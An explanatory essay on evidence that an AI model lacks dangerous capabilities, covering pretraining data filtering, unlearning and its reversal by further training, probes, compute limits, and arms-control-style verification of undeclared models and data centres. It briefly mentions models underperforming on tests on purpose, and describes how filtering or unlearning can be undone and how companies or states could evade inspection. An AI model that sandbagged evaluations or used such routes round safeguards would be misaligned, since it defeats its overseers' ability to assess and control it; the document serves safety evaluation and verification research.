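An inspector of AI companies should likewise ask how few records a dishonest company would need to change, which depends on what the company claims. To lower its model's reported success rate from 30 to 20 percent, a company must falsify about one run in ten, and 22 random checks would probably expose it. A company that claims its model has never succeeded may need to hide only one run. If it changes one success to a failure among 2,000 records, 22 checks have about a 1 percent chance of finding the change, and a 90 percent chance requires checking 1,800 records. For such claims, inspectors should have a program check every record, or rerun the test themselves. In both cases, the calculation covers only the records on the company's list (see "Checking for undeclared models and sites").

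## Evidence of absence from training data, weights and computing power

A test can mislead if the model underperforms on purpose, however many attempts the test includes. Evidence about how a company made the model is less vulnerable to this. For example, if no document in the training data described an obscure laboratory method, the model can't be hiding a memory of it.

Evidence that a model lacks a capability can come from what the developer left out of the training data, what it tried to remove afterwards, what inspectors find in the weights, or how much computing power the training used. This evidence lowers the prior probability that the model has the capability, so a test that fails to find the capability leaves less doubt that it is absent.

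### Leaving the knowledge out

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Before pretraining, a developer can filter out documents about a dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this produces a model that stays ignorant of the subject. The team, mainly from AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed mainly in their training data.

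The researchers targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones. They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and treated any training document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. The strong filter removed every suspect document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used a small classifier to check the suspect documents in the final stage, and removed only about 5 percent of the documents in that stage. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

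The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On a version of WMDP-Bio that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers also removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This was sensible, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

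O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke the safeguard that the study compared with filtering, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

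The extra training was still only about one part in 1,800 of the original, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is small in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost someone with suitable data less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, since an attacker would need the documents but not the test questions.

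Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and use them. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts this way. But no defence in the study worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and put the missing information in the prompt.

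Anyone making a claim based on filtering therefore has to state whether the model can search the web or read documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, also gives outside tools as a reason filtering can't guarantee safety. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information doesn't need the model. That is true of a single fact in a single paper, but a model might be much better than a novice at finding fifty relevant papers and combining the information in them.

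The experiment also tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan or carry out a project. The models were weak for their size because the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

Other results have been less striking. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed only a third of the models' advantage over guessing. The difference in results may be partly due to what developers remove, since Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow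 behaviours.

Several groups have since trained models of different sizes to test whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

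Researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of the computing power used to train the document-filtered model, and less than one 7,000th of that used to train the token-filtered model. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

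Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). So did Maiwald and colleagues in specialised protein models with up to 3 billion weights. This is encouraging, but all three groups used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues, and the leading companies' models are much more capable than any of these. A more capable model might also work out missing knowledge from harmless material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

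The protein study also shows how an average can hide exceptions. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. In the largest model, filtering clearly harmed predictions for the family of viruses that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. A developer that reported only the average could wrongly conclude that its model predicted poorly for influenza too. Training on the missing proteins restored performance, and even for the largest model this cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

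Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder. They filtered out medical documents and used some of them during pretraining to push the model away from predicting medical text. At about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much further training to make this model match an unfiltered one as to do the same with a model that had only been filtered. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the original training.

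Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering alone with only about 100,000 tokens of further training, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. The experiments used different models, data and definitions of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one did. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions about particular facts, which is closer to what an attacker wants. A developer that claims its model resists further training should therefore say how much training it tested, on what data, and what would have counted as recovery.

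Filtering is probably least useful for skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that it doesn't reliably prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text. A company could remove every paper on computer security from the training data, and the model might still find flaws in code because it understands programming.

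### Checking that a company filtered its data

Developers have said little that outsiders could check. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they measured the effect.

An inspector with access to the data could run a separate filter over all of it. The filtering for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use. A larger dataset would cost more to filter, but any company that can afford to train a leading model could afford a full check.

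It is harder to show that the model learned from that dataset and nothing else. A company could filter the main dataset and then add the removed knowledge in a later stage of training, or train the model on answers written by a model trained on unfiltered data. Inspectors would need the logs and checkpoints from every stage. They could also rerun a short stretch of training from one saved checkpoint and check whether it produces the next.

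### Hidden or erased?

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, whereas unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. A common method, RMU, trains the model to produce random-looking internal activity on dangerous text and to process other text as before.

A model may score at chance after unlearning because the facts are gone or because it can no longer retrieve them, and the test result would be the same. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that the unlearning method RMU lowered one model's score on WMDP from 54.4 to 26.5 percent, close to chance, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4 to 55.3 percent. The paper also says that closely related methods may not erase any knowledge, and that further training can bring the knowledge back.

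A retraining test can help distinguish the two:

1. Take a set of facts that the model is supposed to have lost, and divide it into two groups. Nobody should be able to work out the second group from the first.
2. Train the model on the first group.
3. Test it on the second.

If the knowledge is gone, the model should learn only what it is taught. If its score rises sharply on the second group of facts, which it was not taught, those facts were probably still in its weights. The tester should also repeat the same steps with a model that never had the knowledge, because training can raise scores in other ways. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' WMDP scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing answers to biology questions.

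A very low score immediately after unlearning is a poor guide to how much training it would take to restore the ability. Roland and colleagues trained each model on about half a million tokens about the removed subject and recorded its best result. Unlearned models recovered much more of their ability than filtered ones. Rathi and Radford likewise needed 13 times fewer tokens to undo RMU, an unlearning method, than to undo token filtering, even though the RMU model had started out much worse at predicting medical text.

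Newer methods have not settled whether a model has lost the material it was meant to forget. *BLADE* (2026) describes one that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of what a model forgot and what it kept, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Its results still worsened when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material, though this retraining may have taught the model some facts afresh.

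*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared unlearned models that started with nearly identical scores and found that adding a new technique consistently reduced how much knowledge retraining recovered. This is evidence that unlearning can improve, but it does not show that unlearning can prevent recovery entirely. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the finding that current unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does. It also describes unlearned models that answer harmless questions badly when they contain words from the forbidden subject. Those models seem to have learned to react to the words, as one would expect if the knowledge were hidden.

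Unlearning can therefore support a claim that ordinary users, who can't train the model, can't use it for a dangerous capability, but it is weak support for the same claim about someone who has stolen the weights and can train it.

An alternative is to build the model so that the knowledge is easier to remove. During pretraining, Roland and colleagues directed much of what the model learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language into separate modules. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, says that deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the data. An attacker who trained the model for long enough would probably still recover some of the knowledge. The company also keeps the complete model, so inspectors would have to check that the version in use lacks the module.

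### Looking inside the model

Inspectors might use probes to look directly for any knowledge that survives unlearning without showing up in test scores. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. For example, researchers could record the activations for thousands of sentences about viruses and train a probe to tell which sentences are true. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about which are true, even if the model always answers wrongly. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that attackers may be able to use probes as well as further training to recover abilities that developers had tried to filter out of biological models.

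A positive result may still not show that a model has a capability. Rathi and Radford found that probes could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in their filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but the filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams. An inspector who took the probe result as proof of medical knowledge would have been wrong. The probes seem to have detected that the words were unfamiliar to the filtered models, and they did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease.

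A negative result is even weaker evidence. The probe may have looked at the wrong part of the network, the information may take a form too complicated for a simple classifier, or the knowledge may appear only after a particular prompt. Also, many dangerous capabilities are not stored facts. A model could plan a network attack by combining ordinary skills, without any single feature that an inspector could label "hacking".

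Broader interpretability research tries to identify the concepts and processes inside a model, but it can miss abilities in the same ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough for rigorous safety evaluation. The false alarms from internal measurements in the auditing games support that view.

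O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others can study how a network that lacks certain knowledge differs internally from one that has it. Researchers could run a probe on both kinds without knowing which is which, and estimate its detection probability from how often it finds the knowledge in the models that have it. The estimate might not apply to a much larger model, or to one where the knowledge is hidden in another way.

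A formal proof would be far stronger evidence than a probe, because it can cover every input instead of a sample. But proofs exist only for small networks or narrow properties. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for single-layer networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. Other tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that slight changes to a given picture won't change its label. Even the *Deep Ignorance* models are far beyond what these methods can handle. A proof also needs an exact mathematical statement of what to prove, and nobody knows how to write one for "can help a novice make a weapon".

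### Small budgets and low capability

The amount of computing power used in training is much cruder evidence, but using it doesn't require understanding the network. Models trained with more computing power are generally more capable. If no model trained with less than a certain amount has managed a task, a new model trained with a hundredth of that amount probably can't do it either.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, this gives about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, about 440 times as many.

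The inference works only for a general-purpose model that the developer built from scratch. A company that downloads another developer's weights can add a dangerous skill on a tiny budget, as the recovery costs in the protein study suggest. The calculation should therefore include the computing power used to train the original model and any model whose answers served as training data. The calculation can also miss specialised models. By the same rule, training the largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's figure, yet Maiwald and colleagues warn that people could misuse specialised biological models to help design dangerous pathogens.

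The inference also weakens with time, because developers learn to train better models with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from models published up to 2023, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months (95 percent range: roughly 5 to 14 months). If a developer has a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous capability currently requires, the same amount could be enough in about 27 months at the central rate, or in 17 to 47 months across the range.

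Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains appear only when developers train at large scale, so small models have improved much more slowly. If they are right, a small computing budget remains reassuring for longer. Neither estimate is precise enough to show exactly when the reassurance ends, so developers and regulators can rely on this argument only when the margin is very large. A thousandfold margin would last more than six years at Epoch's central rate, and about four at the fastest rate in its range.

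Better training methods don't change a finished checkpoint, but more computing power at the time of use and better scaffolding can still improve its abilities, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. A limit on training therefore has to allow for the computing power users may later put into running the model.

### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Claim it can support | How a company could fake it | Access an inspector needs |
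|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The model lacks detailed knowledge of a subject unless somebody supplies it | Add the knowledge in a later stage of training | The full data, training logs and checkpoints from every stage |
| Unlearning | Users who can't train the model will struggle to recover the knowledge | Suppress only the answers to a known test | Permission to train the model on chosen facts and test it on others |
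| Inspection of internals | Methods that find a known capability in other models don't find it in this one | Hand over a different checkpoint, or train the model to defeat a known probe | Weights and activations, plus models known to have and to lack the capability |
| Small training budget | A general-purpose model built from scratch is probably far less capable than the leading ones | Leave out some training runs, or start from another model's weights | Records of chips, training runs and any earlier models used |

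Of these methods, filtering the training data gives the strongest evidence that a model lacks particular factual knowledge, and showing that it was trained with little computing power rules out the widest range of abilities. But both depend on a complete account of the model's training, so one secret training stage could invalidate them (see "Checking for undeclared models and sites").

A retraining test by outsiders complements training records. It works on the finished model, so it might reveal knowledge from a training stage that the company concealed. If a model was supposedly never trained on a subject but recovers detailed knowledge of it after a few hundred examples, inspectors have a good reason to ask for the records again.

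## Checking for undeclared models and sites

A retraining test can expose a secret stage in the training of a model that inspectors already have, but it can't reveal a model they haven't been shown. When a company or government claims to have no AI system with a certain capability, the claim covers every system it has, while the tests described so far cover only the systems it lists.

Arms-control inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing. Suppose a company declares 20 models, and evaluators find strong evidence that none of them can take over a network. Those results are no evidence about a 21st model that the company didn't declare. A hidden model is also more likely to be dangerous than a declared one, because a company has little reason to hide a harmless model. A reader who thought before the tests that there was a 10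 percent chance of a dangerous hidden model should still think so afterward.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, divide the verification of rules on large AI projects into four tasks:

- checking that the declared training and use of models happened as described;
- testing whether the declared models comply with the rules;
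- checking that known data centres aren't also doing undeclared work;
- checking that there are no hidden data centres.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, and a careful one will choose the weakest. If the search for hidden data centres catches 20 percent of violations and every other check catches 95 percent, the whole system will catch a careful cheater only about 20 percent of the time. More testing of declared models would not raise that figure.

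### South Africa's uranium accounts

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, but President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly admit the weapons had existed until March 1993. The inspectors had to find out whether the list was complete. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need, as roughly enough for a weapon. Nobody can search a whole country for an amount that small.

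Instead, the inspectors worked out how much weapons material the country could have made. An enrichment plant separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium but doesn't create any, so all the uranium-235 that enters the plant must end up in the product or the waste. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If the owner declares 270 kilograms in the product and inspectors measure 440 kilograms in the waste, all the uranium-235 is accounted for. But if the inspectors overestimate the concentration in the waste by only 0.02 percentage points, they could overlook about 20 kilograms, nearly enough for a weapon.

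South Africa had destroyed many of its weapon designs, but it still had the operating records of its enrichment plant and let inspectors use them. The first calculations did not balance, but after more work the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. The government also offered access to any site at any time, within reason, including sites it had not declared. Inspectors visited former weapons facilities and questioned people who had worked on the programme.

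The IAEA reported finding no evidence that the list was incomplete. This was much stronger evidence than a failed search, because the production records limited how much uranium could be missing, though it was not proof. The case was unusually favourable, since the government had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe that it had.

### Iraq's missing records

Iraq had been far less cooperative in the 1990s. Harack and colleagues mention that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would reveal details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him. His obstruction was therefore weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it seemed.

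In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access. Over the next four months, UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, made 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons. In March 2003 the IAEA said it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

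The inspections did not settle the matter because Iraq could not fully account for its past weapons. It had destroyed many of them in 1991 without inspectors present. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed all its anthrax, but it could not show how much it had made or destroyed. It might have hidden some anthrax or just kept poor records. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that nobody should conclude that the missing items existed, but that he could not rule it out. In March he said the remaining work would take months, but the United States and its allies invaded that month.

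The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq, all made before 1991. It was therefore false that Iraq had no chemical weapons of any kind, though true that it had no militarily significant stockpile. Inspectors have a realistic chance of supporting a claim about whether a country has a working programme, but almost no chance of showing that it has no forgotten shells.

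The IAEA could be more confident than Blix partly because making nuclear material usually takes large plants and leaves radioactive traces, whereas someone could keep a dangerous stock of anthrax in an ordinary refrigerator.

### Menzingen's empty containers

Sometimes inspectors need to show only that one place contains no nuclear weapons. In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and several partners rehearsed such an inspection at a former military site near Menzingen, Switzerland. The idea was that a state could move its nuclear weapons into central storage and let inspectors confirm that its other bases had none.

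The inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that objects at the site were not nuclear weapons. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, so inspectors can compare the reading beside a container with the natural background. If the two match, the container does not hold an unshielded plutonium weapon. Uranium is harder to rule out because it gives off few neutrons, and a thin layer of lead stops most of its gamma rays. Inspectors therefore also have to look for heavy shielding.

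UNIDIR judged the approach practical with existing equipment. It also keeps inspectors from learning how a weapon works, because they never examine a real one. But Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so the exercise tested whether the procedure was workable, not how often it would detect a real weapon. A clean result also applies only to one site at one time, and the weapons could be stored somewhere else nearby.

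### What made absence checkable

In these cases, inspectors could check for absence when they had a bounded place to search, a known physical signature to look for, an inventory that had to balance, and rights of access. South Africa met all four conditions fairly well. At Menzingen, inspectors needed no national inventory because the claim covered only one site. Iraq eventually gave broad access, but its inventory had large gaps, and biological weapons have a weak signature.

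| Condition | AI model that somebody has copied | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded place | None, since a copy can be anywhere | Data centres, though a state could hide them or spread the work among them |
| Physical signature | None while the file is in storage | Heat and electricity use, which other industries share |
| Inventory | None, since copying uses nothing up | Possible, by counting chips |
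| Rights of access | None at present between rival states | None at present between rival states |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so nobody notices a loss, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

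Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This would again give inspectors a single site to check, but only if nobody had copied the weights before the monitoring began.

Making a leading model is much harder to hide than storing one. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Such work needs buildings, cooling, a lot of electricity and many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. Most proposals for checking that a declaration is complete therefore rely on detecting the training of a hidden model, on the assumption that very capable models need a great deal of computing power.

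### Counting chips

Inspectors could use AI chips much as the IAEA used uranium in South Africa. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can account for in permitted work, the less can remain for anything hidden. A chip inventory would work roughly as follows:

1. Chip makers hand over their production and sales records.
2. Owners register their chips and where they keep them.
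3. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and check their identifying numbers.
4. Cameras and guards at the exits make sure that no chips leave unrecorded.
5. Inspectors compare the number of chips made with the number they have found.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent for guarding exits. Under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

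Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips should be fairly easy. But millions were already in use when they wrote, and as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Even a good inventory could leave a dangerous gap. Suppose manufacturers have sold a million chips and inspectors find 970,000. The missing 30,000 may be broken, recorded wrongly or running in a secret data centre. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a leading 2023 chip, together they could complete a training run of about 9 × 10^25 operations in three months. That is about nine times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

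Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres in the world, and satellite photographs are unlikely to show which contain AI chips. A developer may also be able to spread training across several ordinary-looking sites. Electricity use is some help. By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so the missing 30,000 would draw about 39 megawatts. But about 500 data centres already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. A state could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power; the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work if the only concern were sites with more than 50,000 chips.

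They also rated how feasible various measures would be. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means some innovation is needed but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time to set up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year | Owners can leave chips out |
| Chip counts at data centres | High | Under 1 year | Covers only sites that inspectors know about |
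| Joint monitoring of exits | High | Under 2 years | Covers only sites that inspectors know about |
| Satellite photographs | High | Under 1 year | Can't reliably tell AI data centres from others |
| Spies, informants and interviews | High | Under 1 year | Depends on somebody talking |
| Sensors that record what chips do | High | 1 to 3 years | A cheater may disguise the work |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
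| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside the chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years | Both sides must trust the device |

These ratings assume that governments want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings. They also rate how easily states could set up a measure, not how likely it is to catch a cheater. Satellite photography gets the highest rating because satellites already exist, even though a photograph may not show whether a warehouse holds a secret AI project or email servers.

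### Watching what the chips do

A complete inventory shows where the chips are but not what they are used for, so a company could train a secret model in a data centre that inspectors visit every month. The proposed remedy is to account for the chips' time. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company can show that permitted work used 6.8 million of them, the remaining 400,000 are equivalent to about 560 chips running all month, which is probably too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

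To show how it used the chips, the company keeps a record of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then rerun random stretches between checkpoints, as they might to check a claim about filtered data, but in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the company's secrets. Rerunning these stretches takes only a small fraction of the original computing power.

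A company might invent records for a training run that never happened, and researchers have not yet shown that they can always catch this. It could also disguise one large run as many small ones, each starting where the last ended. As a possible safeguard, Scher and Thiergart mention requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. More simply, a company could claim that permitted work took longer than it did and use the spare time for something else.

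Power meters could help expose this, since Baker and colleagues expect a cheater's declared work to look unnecessarily slow or to use too much electricity. But Scher and Thiergart suspect that if meters were the only check, a state could disguise training as ordinary use of a model by slowing it about 20 percent. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then checking that later power readings stay close to that pattern.

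Network monitoring may be harder to fool. When many chips train one model, they must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions while sending out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. The slow connections would hinder large training runs, but they would also slow some legitimate work, such as generating video, and the method might stop working if developers learn to train models with less communication.

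Harack and colleagues sort verification techniques into four kinds: monitoring from outside without the other state's help, security features in the AI chips, separate devices elsewhere in the data centre, and information from people. Baker and colleagues count six layers: features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe each layer could eventually be enough to verify compliance by itself, but that the technical ones could probably be evaded unless much more research is done on them.

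Features inside a chip would show most clearly what it is doing, but many existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a hostile state. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices would avoid this expense. Harack and colleagues think some might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install, while Scher and Thiergart expect a tamper-proof version to take two to five years.

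People are the most useful source for finding a hidden site, because a whistleblower can reveal a data centre that has no meters or network taps. Baker and colleagues propose giving staff regular private contact with inspectors, protecting anonymous reports, and perhaps offering rewards. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, leaving inspectors fewer potential informants.

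### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site that another party suspects, whether or not the site has been declared. The visits that European states agreed to in Stockholm in 1986 worked this way. In AI, a challenge inspection might follow unexplained electricity demand, a satellite photograph of large cooling units or an informant's tip.

Baker and colleagues treat such inspections only as a supplement to the six layers. A state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or divide the work among small sites that nobody would think to visit. But few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and a state that hired one would have to trust the company's employees to keep the secret.

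The right to inspect is also useless if nobody exercises it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, say that states have historically not used formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. The triggers would draw on electricity data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies share voluntarily.

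This would remove a political obstacle, but data from declared data centres can't reveal an undeclared site. Electricity and export records are more promising for finding one. Governments would also have to decide how sensitive the trigger for an inspection should be. Suppose it covers 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which hides an AI project, and it wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Inspectors would have about 20 false alarms to investigate as well as, at best, one real case. That seems manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. The hosts might object more strongly than the inspectors, because each false alarm would bring foreigners into a factory with no hidden project.

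### Inspecting whole laboratories

Most of these proposals need new technology because they try to protect secrets. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments could do without it. Under their plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would let each other's inspectors work inside their leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. They could also use AI agents to search the material for violations.

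Choussat and Khoja, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, note that the companies already record much of this for their own purposes. They designed the plan to enforce a slowdown in AI development, but the access it gives inspectors would also let them look for models missing from a company's list. Training a large model in secret would be very difficult if inspectors could see the jobs running on every cluster. The plan would give inspectors far more access than OpenAI has promised its outside assessors.

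The plan is weaker against projects outside the known companies. To find these, Choussat and Khoja would compare the chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that visible projects declare, then check satellite images and electricity use. They describe this as straightforward, which is probably right for a project as large as the leading companies' own, because it would need an enormous number of chips. They are too optimistic about a project with only a few thousand chips, because the records would have to be almost perfect to reveal such a small discrepancy.

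They also play down the loss of secrets, arguing that AI companies are so easy to spy on that inspectors would reveal little a rival state could not steal anyway. This is plausible for research ideas that circulate freely among employees, but less so for military or intelligence work in the same data centres. A government might also prefer the risk of theft, which it can try to reduce, to the certainty of handing the information over.

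### How much assurance is enough?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that verification that gives greater assurance tends to expose more secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. A rival could use the same facts to work out how quickly the inspected state can expand its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

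Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks this creates a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better software for analysing the data doesn't necessarily help, because software that can find signs of a forbidden training run can probably also find things the inspected state had good reason to keep private, perhaps years later in stored records.

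Daley also argues that nobody can decide on technical grounds alone when verification is adequate. His example is the negotiation of a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. By his account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

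Science could not settle the dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would give them a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would give them a 14 percent chance. A scientist can calculate both figures, but whether the extra 8 points are worth four more visits by foreign inspectors depends on how much harm one secret test would do and how much the inspectors might learn.

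Opponents of an agreement can also use technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban treated this as a fatal flaw, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. Daley expects similar disputes over hidden chips and more efficient training. He recommends that states agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty. He would also require monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other information and to let the inspected state check what they collected. He thinks these measures would slow the cycle of doubt and dispute but not end it.

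The usual reply to demands for certainty is that a verification system only has to catch significant violations, and early enough to respond. Daley agrees, writing that we "will not prove the negative" but need to detect consequential cheating in time. An advantage of this standard is that negotiators can attach numbers to it.

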